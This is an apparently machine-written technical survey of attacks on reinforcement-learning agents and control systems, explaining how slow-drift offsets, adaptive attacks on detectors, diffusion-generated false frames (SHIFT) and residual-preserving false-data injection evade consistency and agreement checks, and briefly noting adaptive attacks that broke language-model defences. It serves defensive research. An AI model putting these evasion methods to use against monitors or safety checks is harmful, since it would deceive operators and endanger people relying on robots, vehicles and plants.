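# Defending reinforcement-learning agents against attackers who know the domain, and why consistency checks fail

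## What attackers can change, what they can know, and what a consistency check assumes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. A photo classifier, by contrast, learns from pictures that people have already labelled. *The Faults in Our π*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), an early survey of the security problems in reinforcement learning, lists driverless vehicles, smart grids, air traffic management and algorithmic trading among its current and envisioned uses. Somebody could profit from an agent that acts badly in any of these uses.

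Suppose a robot carries parcels down a warehouse corridor to a loading bay. At each step it receives an observation, here a report of its position, and picks an action (forward, left, right or stop). Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. The robot receives a reward of −1 for each step before delivery, 10 for delivery and −50 for a collision. An episode is one run, from the start to the delivery or collision. The return is the total reward over the episode, often with later rewards counted less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9 and the robot delivers on its third step, the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

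The usual formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, write it as a tuple (S, A, P, R, ρ₀, γ). S is the set of states the environment can be in and A the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action (this is what "Markov" means). R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, ρ₀ the distribution of starting states, and γ the discount, 0.9 in the corridor. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

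J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

In an attack on the observations, the attacker replaces the true state s with a false state s̃. The agent then draws its action from π(· | s̃), while the next state and the reward still depend on s. Studies commonly limit the attacker with a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any one number in the observation.

### Five points of attack

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a more recent survey, lists observations, the obvious target, among the most extensively studied. Behzadan and Munir give the example of lasers that blind a self-driving car's cameras. An attacker may instead tamper with the actuators, the motors and valves that carry out the agent's actions, so that a robot turns left when its policy selected a right turn. During training, this also corrupts what the agent learns, because it records the outcome against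 an action it never performed.

Agents that share a task also depend on messages, and one false report of a blocked corridor can reroute a whole fleet. The fourth target is training feedback, which covers the rewards and stored experience from which the agent learns. Behzadan and Munir describe a vehicle whose reward depends on its distance from the destination, as measured by GPS. An attacker who transmits false GPS signals corrupts the reward and may teach the vehicle wrong routes.

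The fifth target is the behaviour of others. In a game or on a shared road, an agent's environment includes the moves of its opponents, who can do harm with legal moves and without falsifying anything. According to *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), existing detectors work only against attackers who manipulate the environment.

### Degrees of knowledge

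An attacker who knows nothing about the environment can inject noise but can't predict its effect. A domain-aware attacker knows the environment's dynamics and can use them to plan. In Behzadan and Munir's example, the video game Pong, an attacker who knows how the ball moves and can watch the agent's actions can foresee where the game is heading and plan a sequence of false images to exploit it. If the attacker sees those actions only intermittently, this planning may become infeasible. An attack is context-aware when its timing and content fit the current situation.

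An attacker who knows the policy can compute, for each observation, a small change that makes the agent switch from its preferred action to another, and can also tell which moments are worth attacking. Behzadan and Munir report an experiment by Lin and colleagues on Atari games, in which the attacker altered an image only when the agent's best and worst actions differed strongly in value. Altering a quarter of the images did as much damage as altering all of them. Keeping the policy secret gives limited protection, since an attacker can train a copy on the same task and use it to design perturbations. In earlier tests by Behzadan and Munir, more than 70% of the perturbations worked on both the copy and the original.

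The fourth level is knowledge of the defence itself, which makes the attacker adaptive. The levels are not strictly cumulative, since a warehouse worker may know the building thoroughly but nothing about the robot's software. For anyone who relies on a check, the fourth level matters most.

### Scores, thresholds and a hidden premise

Nearly all of these checks compute a score and compare it with a threshold. A consistency check measures how far an input is from what would be expected from the history, a physical model or a prediction, and accepts the input if this score is below a threshold τ. An agreement check computes the share of sources that make the same report, and accepts the report if that share is high enough, typically more than half.

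Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) illustrate the idea in *ADC* with a stop sign at an intersection. An attacker alters the sign's pixels so that an object detector labels it a speed-limit sign. Speed-limit signs do not normally stand at intersections, so the new label clashes with the rest of the scene. To measure the clash, the defence they studied trains one small network per type of object to reconstruct a numerical description of that object's usual surroundings. A large reconstruction error means the surroundings do not fit the label.

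The threshold has to allow for sensor noise and unexpected events that no attacker caused, or it will produce false alarms. Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt one image detector in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, and it caught 81% of attacks but also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. Choosing a threshold is even harder in reinforcement learning. Behzadan and Munir point out that an agent that explores keeps changing the distribution of its own training data, and that many trained agents still act partly at random, so an odd action may be normal.

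All this rests on a premise that designers seldom state: a harmful input will look unusual. Write H for the set of inputs that would lower the return and C for the set that the check accepts. The check protects the agent only if H and C have no member in common. Yet the score depends on expectations and the harm depends on the return, and there is no general reason why the two should line up. A designer who tries the check on last year's attacks learns that those attacks fall outside C. The attacker searches the overlap. (Sometimes no score can remove it: theorists have proved that certain attacks are undetectable.)

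An example with invented numbers shows how large the overlap can be. The warehouse robot predicts its next position by adding its latest commanded movement to the last report it accepted, and it rejects any new report more than 0.2 m from that prediction. If an attacker suddenly shifts the report by 5 m, the residual (the difference between the reported and predicted positions) is 5 m, and the robot rejects the report. If the attacker instead adds 0.1 m at the first step, 0.2 m at the second, 0.3 m at the third, and so on, the residual is only 0.1 m each time, because each prediction starts from a report that already contains the previous error. After 50 steps, every report has passed the check, but the reported position is 5 m off, and a robot that relies on it stops 5 m short of the loading bay.

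The reported position is zₜ = pₜ + cₜ, where pₜ is the true position and cₜ is the attacker's offset. The predicted position is zₜ₋₁ plus the commanded movement. If the motors carry out the command exactly, the change in true position cancels with the commanded movement, and the residual is cₜ − cₜ₋₁. The threshold therefore limits how fast the offset can grow but not how large it can get. An attacker who adds 0.2 m per step, the most the threshold allows, reaches an offset of 5 m in only 25 steps.

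Real vehicles face the same problem. *SoK* (2022), a review of sensor spoofing, notes that slight, continuous shifts of the GPS position can guide a vehicle to the wrong destination. *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022) models a stealthy attack as an offset that starts too small to notice easily and grows exponentially.

A better score would compare each position report with a count of wheel turns from the start of the run; the drift would cross the 0.2 m line at the third step. But wheels slip and the count's error grows, which is one reason to use position reports in the first place. A more practical remedy is to add up the residuals over time, because ordinary errors fall on both sides and largely cancel, while a drift always pushes the same way. In *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022), a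 cumulative-sum test caught a persistent bias on all of a vehicle's sensors at once in under 3.3 seconds. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes a ground robot that drove into a forbidden area without triggering a plain threshold detector; tests of whether the residuals still looked random raised more alarms. An attacker can respond by making the drift slower. *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) derives the trade-off for an attack on drones that needs access only to the GPS signal. Smaller steps are stealthier but take longer to push the drone a given distance off course.

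### Testing with attackers who know the defence

So a new score may stop the old drift and still fail against a drift designed for the new score. The only informative test is to let someone design that drift. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that is built after the defence has been completely specified and that uses the specification. If the designers then change the defence, the earlier test no longer counts, and the attacker gets to design a new attack.

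In image classification, Carlini and Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too small to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. They attacked each method as an attacker who didn't know about the detector, one who knew its type but not its trained parameters, and one who knew everything about it. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers believed even against the attacker who didn't know about them, and the fully informed attacker evaded all ten. An ordinary attack searches for the smallest change to a picture that makes the classifier err. To evade the detectors, they added a penalty for being detected and ran the search again.

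Carlini and Wagner also concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial pictures from ordinary ones. One detector flagged pictures whose internal representation lay far from those of the training pictures. On CIFAR, a standard set of small colour photographs, it scored the adversarial picture as more typical than the original 80% of the time, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade it. Another method worked on handwritten digits because the margins of the digit images are almost always blank and the attack had left faint marks there. This difference was specific to the dataset, and an attacker who knew of it could leave the margins alone.

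A failed attack doesn't show that a defence is secure, because a better attack may succeed. One detector ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged pictures on which the answers varied. It caught 60% of the pictures from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They then changed the quantity that the search minimised and succeeded 98% of the time.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) showed how common that mistake had become. By then, nearly all designers tested their defences against adaptive attacks of some sort. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one with well-known tools.

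Two of the thirteen closely resemble the checks in this field. One was a consistency check for speech recognition, which transcribed the opening part of a recording separately and compared the result with the opening of the full transcript. The attackers searched for a recording that would be transcribed as their chosen sentence, and whose opening part would be transcribed as the opening of that sentence. They fooled both the recogniser and the check 100% of the time, and the median distortion they needed rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536. The other was an agreement check, a majority vote of three networks that stored their numbers at different levels of precision. The attackers averaged the three outputs and attacked the average, which produced inputs that misled the networks together and cut the vote's accuracy to 1.5%.

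Yin and colleagues did the equivalent for the stop sign. Their attack first finds pixels that make the detector classify the sign as a speed limit, then works out what description of the surroundings the check would accept, and finally adjusts the whole picture to produce both. In most cases it fooled the detector over 85% of the time and passed the check over 80% of the time.

It may seem unfair to grant the attacker so much, since a real one will rarely hold the defender's code. The evidence suggests that this matters less than it should. Carlini and Wagner trained their own version of one defence on half of the training pictures, attacked that, and found that the results fooled a version trained on the other half 98% of the time. For some attacks even less will do: *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) evaded a context check without seeing any of the victim's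 decisions, by choosing false labels that plausibly occur together. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, add that an attacker can learn the defence by interacting with it. They used reinforcement learning to tune attacks from a system's bare answers, and so got past a detector that looks for suspiciously similar queries. (They also built a defence that adapts in turn and withstood an earlier adaptive attack, so the advantage need not always lie with the attacker.)

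The same pattern has since appeared in language models, where Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke twelve defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. In reinforcement learning, Andam and colleagues tested defences against attackers that are themselves learning systems, and how well these learn depends on their settings. They trained 432 attackers with different settings against each of six defended agents, and the settings of the strongest 5% hardly overlapped from one agent to the next. An attacker tuned against one defence is thus a poor test of another, and a designer who tries only a few settings will unintentionally overrate the defence. Andam and colleagues then tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, where earlier work typically used 30 to 200. Testing this thoroughly took a lot of computation, about 8,300 processor-hours per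 simulated robot for the six methods.

Andam and colleagues also found that average returns can hide severe failures. Some attackers reduced one agent's return to almost nothing, yet that agent had the highest mean and median return over the 432 attackers, ahead of an agent that never collapsed. They recommend reporting the lowest return, or the average over the worst few percent of attackers. That percentage should depend on the use. Where a rare failure is unacceptable, only the very worst cases count, but in less critical settings, ranking agents by the single worst attacker may be too conservative.

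## Game and driving agents that compare each image with a predicted one

Many game-playing and driving agents act on images, and successive images are closely related. A car ten metres ahead in one frame will still be there in the next. An agent can therefore predict each image from the ones before it and compare the prediction with the actual image. A photo classifier can't do this because the pictures it receives are unrelated.

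Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, turned the idea into a defence, as far as they knew the first of its kind. (Three of the four authors had also worked on the selectively timed Atari attack that Behzadan and Munir report.)

### Running the policy twice

Their frame predictor is a neural network that takes the last few frames, together with the actions the agent took, and outputs an estimate x̂ₜ of the current frame. The agent then runs its policy on the estimate and again on the frame xₜ that it actually received. Each run gives a probability for every available action, and the detector adds up the differences:

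D = Σₐ | π(a | x̂ₜ) − π(a | xₜ) |

If D exceeds a threshold H, the detector flags the frame and the agent acts on the estimate instead.

In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a figure across a busy road. Suppose a car is approaching and the policy, run on the estimate, gives waiting a probability of 0.8 and moving forward and moving back 0.1 each. An attacker has altered the received frame so that the policy, run on that frame, gives moving forward 0.8 and waiting and moving back 0.1 each. With these invented numbers, D is 0.7 + 0.7 + 0 = 1.4, out of a possible 2.

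Comparing the two images pixel by pixel would work badly, because a predicted image is never exact and the attacks change each pixel very little. Comparing the actions leaves out every difference that doesn't affect the agent's choice, so the score tracks the harm more closely than most consistency checks do. If the estimate is accurate, an attacker who keeps D below H can't raise the probability of any action by more than H/2.

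Lin and colleagues tested the detector on five Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man) and trained a predictor for each on a million frames. They then attacked the agents at a random half of the steps, using three standard methods of computing adversarial examples. None of the methods could change a pixel by more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than one of the 255 steps of grey in an ordinary digital image. They counted only the attacks that changed the agent's action, because counting failed attempts would have made the detector look better than it was.

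In all five games, the method compared favourably with three detectors borrowed from image classification, which examine each frame separately. Agents that switched to the prediction after an alarm kept much of their score even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames.

In another trial, the attacker altered 200 frames in a row, and D still separated the attacked stretches from the normal ones. By then the predictor had only attacked frames as input, but its estimates were still usable because the attacker had tuned the changes to mislead the policy, and they had little effect on a different network.

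The method also needs good predictions. In Pong, detection got worse when Lin and colleagues used predictors with less training. They recommended the method for controlled settings, such as games and indoor robots, and expected difficulties in the open world, where scenes vary too much to predict well.

Lin and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew every parameter of the policy but did not know that the detector existed. They discussed what a better-informed attacker might do but did not test it. Such an attacker could start several steps early and mislead the predictor as well, though a longer attack should be easier to notice. Or the attacker could craft past frames so that the predictor outputs an image that fools the policy, but they knew of no predictor that anyone could manipulate this way.

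An attacker can more simply show the agent a false but believable sequence of frames. A predictor that has received several frames of an empty road will predict an empty road. If the next false frame also shows one, the policy responds similarly to the predicted and false frames, so D is close to zero. The drifting position reports passed the warehouse robot's check in the same way. But in 2017, attackers had no convenient way to produce false frames of this quality.

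### A detector that its designers attacked

Five years later, *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) did test a related defence against an attacker who knew about it. The agents were simulated robots, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, and each observation was a list of 11 to 376 readings instead of an image.

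The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Xiong and colleagues trained it only on normal sequences of observations, so it reconstructs abnormal ones badly. It raises an alarm if any reading differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. A second network, the denoiser, then supplies a cleaned observation to the policy. They trained the denoiser on pairs of clean and attacked observations, which they produced without making a robot fall, by computing attacks on recorded data.

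The defence worked well in most cases against attackers who did not know about it. One four-legged robot earned a reward of −351 under one attack without the defence and 5,404 with it, but under another of the four attacks the defended robot earned only 1,042. When nobody was attacking, the defended robots kept at least 91% of their normal reward.

The informed attacker treats the denoiser and the policy as a single network and searches for observations that make the pair act badly. To get past the detector, the attacker also penalises any difference between the observation and the detector's reconstruction of it. In the worst case this cut the reward by a further 28%.

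But the reward rose in 23 of the 40 combinations of robot, policy and attack, once by 63%. Xiong and colleagues explain that it is hard to fool the policy and the detector together, and that randomness in both networks hinders the search. That may well be true of the search they ran, but an informed attacker can always use the uninformed attack instead, so knowing the defence should never reduce the damage. Where it did, the search had probably got stuck, and a better one might succeed, as it did for Carlini and Wagner against a randomised image detector. The 28% is therefore best read as a lower bound on what an informed attacker can achieve.

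### Checking objects against their surroundings

A driving system often has a separate object detector that marks the cars, signs and people in each image. A check can test whether these objects belong together, even without earlier frames. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the defence that Yin and colleagues evaded with their altered stop sign.

Its autoencoders, one for each category of object, learn four kinds of context. Overlapping regions of the same object should receive the same label. Objects that appear together should be a plausible combination, with plausible relative sizes and positions. Each object should fit the background next to it, and it should fit the whole scene.

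Li and colleagues tried six types of attack on two large collections of photographs. They measured the results by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked region gets a higher reconstruction error than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Nine of the twelve values were above 0.95, and the lowest was 0.869.

A check with a high ROC-AUC can still miss many attacks or raise frequent false alarms, depending on its threshold. In Li and colleagues' test on 1,000 altered stop signs, the check caught 93% when allowed to flag 10% of clean regions, but only 54% when allowed to flag 0.1%. At the stricter setting, a car that examines ten regions in each of ten images per second would still get a false alarm about every ten seconds.

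The attackers in these tests knew the object detector completely but did not try to satisfy the context check, and they altered only one object or region per image. Yin and colleagues, a team that included four of the check's designers, dropped both restrictions. On one of the photo collections, ordinary attacks that made the detector mislabel an object got past the check 20% of the time, compared with 91% for the team's adapted attacks. The adapted attacks caused a wrong label slightly less often (89% against 97%), but the share of all attempts that both caused a wrong label and got past the check rose from about 19% to 80%. The team set the check's threshold to flag a tenth of all clean images, which favours the defence.

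The altered images show how the attack passes the check. In one, the object detector labelled a car as a television and part of the car park as a table beneath it. In another, it labelled a car as a bicycle and detected a person on top of it. The table and the person came from the search for surroundings that would pass the check, not from the attacker's instructions.

Attackers did not need access to the real check. Yin and colleagues trained a copy of it on different photographs, and the attacks they made against the copy got past the original at about the same rate.

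Context did make attacks somewhat harder. When Yin and colleagues allowed changes only to the target object, they fooled the object detector 67% of the time instead of 89%. Attacks also tended to succeed less often in images with more objects, probably because the attacker had to keep all of them consistent. An attacker who can only put a sticker on a road sign therefore has a harder task than one with access to the camera's data. Still, 89% of the single-object attacks that fooled the detector also passed the check.

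### Removing the attack with diffusion models

Later defences for image-based agents focused on cleaning the observation. The most effective used diffusion models, which learn to turn noisy images back into clean ones step by step. This process can remove small malicious changes along with the noise.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two such defences from 2024. DMBP, by Yang and Xu, uses the agent's recent history to recover the true state from an attacked image. DP-DQN, by Sun and Zheng, generates a set of states the agent might be in and combines this set with a policy trained for the worst of them.

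Both did well against the attacks of the time. A common one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in small steps, within a fixed limit, to push the agent away from its best action. Sun and colleagues set the limit at 15/255 per pixel, about twenty times the limit Lin and colleagues used. Against a DP-DQN agent playing Freeway, PGD changed the action in only 3.2% of steps. The agent's return was 29.0, compared with 34.1 for an undefended agent with no attack.

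Sun and colleagues, two of whom had designed DP-DQN, doubted that this was real robustness. In attacked images from a driving simulator, the noise was easy to see, but the pedestrians were still in their original positions. Any defence that removes the noise will recover the correct scene from such an image, so the attacks had hardly tested what happens when an image shows a false scene.

### Images that tell a false story

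In their own attack, SHIFT (November 2025), the attacker trains a diffusion model on recordings of the environment to generate a believable next frame from the recent frames and actions. During the attack, the attacker steers the model towards images that lead the agent to choose an action that is bad in the true situation. An autoencoder trained on normal frames keeps the images realistic. Stronger steering does more damage but makes the images less realistic.

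Sun and colleagues call a state valid if an agent could reach it by some course of action, and they call an image realistic if it lies within a small distance of a valid state. They then define three properties of an attack.

An image changes the meaning if the valid state nearest to it is not the true one. Cleaning fails on such images because even a perfect denoiser would move each image to the nearest valid state. That state is normally the true one for a PGD image, but for a SHIFT image it is the situation the attacker made up.

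Historical alignment requires that this nearest valid state have a nonzero probability of following the last k images the agent observed, so an unlikely event is still acceptable.

Trajectory faithfulness requires the observed images oᵢ to stay close to the true states sᵢ over the same period:

Σᵢ ‖oᵢ − sᵢ‖ ≤ δ

Here δ is a chosen limit. The agent can't compute this sum itself, since it does not know the true states.

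SHIFT has two versions, which generate the next image from different histories. Suppose a car is approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and removes the pedestrian, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. SHIFT-I starts from what the agent has observed, including earlier false images, and gradually builds an imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crosswalk. In both cases the car drives on. In Freeway, SHIFT-O can insert an extra car so that the agent waits needlessly, while SHIFT-I can show the agent an open road when a car is right in front of it.

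Such an attack requires access to the agent's policy, the true state at every step and control over the images. SHIFT takes about 0.2 seconds per image on the graphics card that Sun and colleagues used, which they consider fast enough for real-time use. However, the Atari agents of Lin and colleagues chose 15 actions per second of play, which leaves only 0.07 seconds for each. At that pace, the attacker would need faster hardware or a game that pauses until each image is ready.

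### Is there a three-way trade-off?

Sun and colleagues argue that current attacks can achieve only two of three properties: changing the meaning of the image, fitting the observed history, and staying close to the true images. They call this a fundamental trilemma. PGD with a small budget fits the history and stays close to the true images but leaves the meaning intact. SHIFT-O changes the meaning and stays close to the true images but does not fit the history, for example when a pedestrian suddenly disappears. SHIFT-I changes the meaning and fits the history but departs from the true images.

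"Fundamental" is too strong for it, because they give no proof and describe an attack that does better on all three as an open problem. The definitions don't rule out such an attack. For example, the ball in Pong covers only a few pixels. Suppose an attacker shows it leaving the opponent's paddle at a slightly different but possible angle. Each false frame follows from the one before and is nearly identical to the true frame, yet the agent moves its paddle to the wrong place.

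Their measurements in Freeway don't show a sharp trade-off either. On a standard measure of similarity to the true image, where 1 means identical, SHIFT-O scored 0.999, slightly higher than the weakest PGD attack, which scored 0.997 with a budget of 1/255. SHIFT-I scored 0.990, and PGD with a budget of 15/255 scored 0.746.

To measure alignment, Sun and colleagues computed how far brightness has to move across the picture to turn one frame into the next. The scores for the two versions of SHIFT and the weak PGD attack differed by less than the variation between measurements. But this measure is poorly suited to the inconsistency that matters, because a small figure can vanish from a street without moving much brightness, even though anyone watching would notice.

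### What SHIFT broke and what it left standing

SHIFT lowered the DP-DQN agent's return in Freeway far more than the older PGD attack did. The return was 29.0 under PGD at 15/255, 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. The attacks changed the agent's action in 3%, 23% and 51% of steps, respectively.

The return evidently depends on whether the attacker changes important actions, not only on how many change. Rotating each image by one degree changed slightly more actions than SHIFT-O (27%), but the return fell only to 27.2. A rotation leaves the distance between the figure and the cars unchanged.

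Sun and colleagues write that SHIFT can break "all known defenses" and lower returns by more than 50% in various environments. They tested it against five defences. Two were the diffusion methods, and the other three were SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN, which train the policy itself to react less to small changes in its input. The table gives mean returns in Freeway over ten runs, with an attack at every step.

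| Defence | SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 |

All of these are well below 34.1, but some of the defences helped. Against SHIFT-O, DP-DQN and DMBP preserved about 20 points that the undefended agent lost. Against SHIFT-I, DP-DQN did no better than no defence. The SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN agents kept more than half of the unattacked score in every Freeway test, although neither method was designed for false scenes.

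Results were worse in Pong and the driving simulator. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and every defended agent scored below −20 under SHIFT-I. In the driving simulator, an undefended agent earned 40.3 without an attack, but no agent earned more than 6.2 when SHIFT-I attacked at every step.

Sun and colleagues also limited the attacks to a quarter of the steps, chosen for their importance. SHIFT-O then lost much of its effect in Freeway, where the DP-DQN agent scored 28.0, only a little below its result under PGD. The true images between attacks evidently help the agent recover. SHIFT-I remained just as harmful, with a return of 7.4, but for this attack the limit applies only to the steps at which it steers the images towards bad actions. At the other steps it still feeds the agent generated images to keep the false trajectory continuous, so the agent never receives a true image that could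 help it recover.

Sun and colleagues also left out two game-theoretic defences, GRAD and PROTECTED, which prepare a policy for a range of possible attackers. Both take more than 20 hours to train even for fairly simple simulated robots, and Sun and colleagues judged that they would need too much computation for images. That is a fair reason to leave them out, but the study doesn't show whether SHIFT would defeat them. The study's claim holds for five defences that are practical for image-based agents.

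The tests of detectors were even narrower. Sun and colleagues tried two statistical alarms that monitor the movement of brightness between frames, and neither detected SHIFT. Both also missed PGD at 1/255 and the one-degree rotation, so evading them is weak evidence that an attack is hard to detect. They then tried DIRE, a method for recognising images made by diffusion models. It flagged more than 95% of ordinary generated frames from Pong and Freeway but fewer than 5% of SHIFT's. Sun and colleagues suspect that the steering pushes the images away from what a diffusion model would normally produce, which leads DIRE to classify them as genuine.

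They did not test Xiong and colleagues' autoencoder or a detector that compares actions, like Lin and colleagues'. Comparing actions might catch the start of a SHIFT-O attack. If the recent frames are true, the predicted frame will still show the pedestrian. The policy then brakes when given the predicted frame but keeps driving when given the received one, so D is large.

SHIFT-I would be harder to detect because it corrupts the history that the predictor uses. It may still be detectable, because it ignores the agent's latest action when it generates an attack image, which allows a wider range of misleading images. The predictor uses that action, so it might predict that the figure has moved when the false image shows it standing still. An informed attacker could generate images consistent with the action, but that would narrow the range of misleading images available.

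### One trusted image

Sun and colleagues point out a weakness in their own attack, SHIFT-I. The false trajectory it shows the agent differs so much from the real one that a single view of the true state exposes it, if that view comes before the attack succeeds. The view might come from a second camera with a separate connection, or from a moment when the attacker loses control of the feed.

If false histories were distributed exactly like true ones (a KL divergence of zero), no test that relied on the history alone could distinguish them, however good its predictor. Detecting such an attack requires a view from outside the stream of images that the attacker controls.

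SHIFT-O's images are so similar to the true ones that a test of overall similarity would accept them. The agent could instead use the 2017 method with the trusted image, running the policy on both images and comparing the actions. Removing a pedestrian hardly changes the image but should change the action from braking to driving on. This comparison works only if the second camera covers the same stretch of road and the policy can interpret its images.

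Timing limits both uses. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 m in a second, so a trusted image that arrives once per second may come too late to protect someone already on the crossing.

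## Control systems that compare sensor readings with a physical model

A trusted second camera helps a driving agent because two views of the same road must agree. Control systems in power grids, waterworks and vehicles apply the same idea to many sensors, since physical laws relate the sensors' readings. Such a system can combine the readings into one estimate of the state of the plant (the equipment it controls) and then check how well each reading fits that estimate. If a reinforcement-learning agent runs the plant and receives this estimate as its observation, any error that passes the check reaches the agent's policy.

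Engineers developed these checks to find faults such as a stuck valve or a failing thermometer. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems*, point out that attacks differ from faults because someone designs them, and can design them to evade existing diagnostic methods.

### Least squares and the residual

Suppose two water pipes join into a third, and a meter measures the flow in each of the three. The unknown state x consists of the flows in the first two pipes. The readings y are

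y = Hx + noise

where H is a matrix with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), one for each meter. The last row adds the two flows together. If the true flows are 2 and 3 litres per second and there is no noise, the readings are (2, 3, 5).

With noise, usually no pair of flows fits all three readings exactly. Least-squares estimation picks the pair x̂ that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the actual and predicted readings, which gives x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy. The control system then computes the residual, r = y − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if the length of r exceeds a threshold.

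An attacker who raises the first reading by 1 produces the readings (3, 3, 5). The best fit is now 2.67 for each of the first two pipes and 5.33 for the third, so every reading differs from the fit by 0.33 and the residual has length 0.58. With precise meters, that triggers the alarm. But if the attacker also raises the third reading by 1, the readings are (3, 3, 6). Flows of 3 and 3 fit these readings perfectly, so the residual is zero even though the estimate for the first pipe is wrong by 1.

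Liu, Ning and Reiter proved the general result in 2009, in work on power grids, and ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, restate it. For any vector c, adding a = Hc to the readings shifts the estimate by exactly c and leaves the residual as it was. The proof takes two lines:

new estimate = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(y + Hc) = x̂ + c

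new residual = y + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂ = r

In the example, c is (1, 0) and a is (1, 0, 1). The result also holds with noise, because the attack doesn't change the residual. A stricter threshold therefore doesn't help. The attacker needs to know H, which describes how the pipes and meters are connected, but not the readings.

The clumsy attack changes the readings by (1, 0, 0), which is the sum of (0.67, −0.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.33, −0.33). The first part has the form Hc and causes the entire error in the estimate. The second part causes the entire residual and has no effect on the estimate. The residual therefore measures only the harmless part of an attack, and the test catches clumsy attackers because their changes happen to include this part as well as the harmful one.

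### How many meters to protect

An operator can protect a meter with a sealed cable or with authenticated messages, so that the attacker can't change its reading. In the example, an attack is undetectable if the change to the third reading equals the sum of the changes to the first two. Protecting one meter isn't enough:

- If the first meter is safe, the attacker can add (0, 1, 1).
- If the second is safe, (1, 0, 1) still works.
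- If the third is safe, the attacker can add (1, −1, 0), which moves one unit of flow from one pipe to the other and leaves the total correct.

Protecting any two meters removes all of these attacks, because if two of the changes are zero, the third must be too. In general, the protected rows of H must determine the state by themselves. This is expensive in a large plant, because the operator needs at least as many protected meters as unknowns.

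An attacker can still make small changes to the remaining meter's reading, but the residual now limits their size. If the threshold is 0.3 and there is no noise, the attacker can change the third reading by at most 0.52, which shifts each estimated flow by no more than 0.17. Authentication protects only the message, not the sensor, so someone who holds a lighter to a thermometer still gets a false reading accepted.

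### Readings that must fit the past

The pipe example treats each set of readings separately. Most control systems also predict the next readings from the previous estimate. This makes a perfectly hidden attack harder because, as ud din and colleagues explain, the attacker has to meet a second condition. If the plant's state follows xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ when nobody intervenes, the false offset has to follow the same rule, cₜ₊₁ = Acₜ.

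For the warehouse robot, A is 1, so a constant offset stays hidden. In a plant that settles by itself, such as a heater that cools to room temperature, a perfectly hidden offset must fade at the plant's own rate. To keep it from fading, an attacker must accept some residual at every step. In a plant that is unstable without control, such as a pole balanced on its end, a hidden offset grows by itself. In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) found that such plants are more vulnerable the faster they diverge, and gave conditions under which no detector can reveal the attack.

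### Heating a real plant without an alarm

In *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, Umsonst and Sandberg (2021) tried such attacks on real equipment at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. They used a teaching kit with two small heaters and two temperature sensors. A controller read the sensors once per second and kept both heaters near 40 °C.

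The attacker knew the physical model, the controller's design and the detector, and could read and change the temperature readings, but could not see the controller's internal values. The attack replaced each true reading with the controller's prediction plus a residual the attacker chose, so the true temperatures had no influence on the controller and the attacker decided what the detector received.

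This requires knowing the controller's prediction, so the attacker first eavesdrops on the sensor readings and runs a copy of the controller on them. The copy starts from the wrong internal values, but with the standard controller in these tests, the mismatch shrank by about 5.5% per second and was below 0.00000003 after 300 seconds. If the detector also has an internal value, the attacker feeds the detector inconspicuous residuals for another 120 seconds, until that value is known. The main attack then lasts half an hour and uses the residuals that should change a temperature most without raising an alarm.

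The table compares the temperature rise Umsonst and Sandberg predicted for each setup with the rise they measured. The main attack in the trial with injected noise lasted only 15 minutes.

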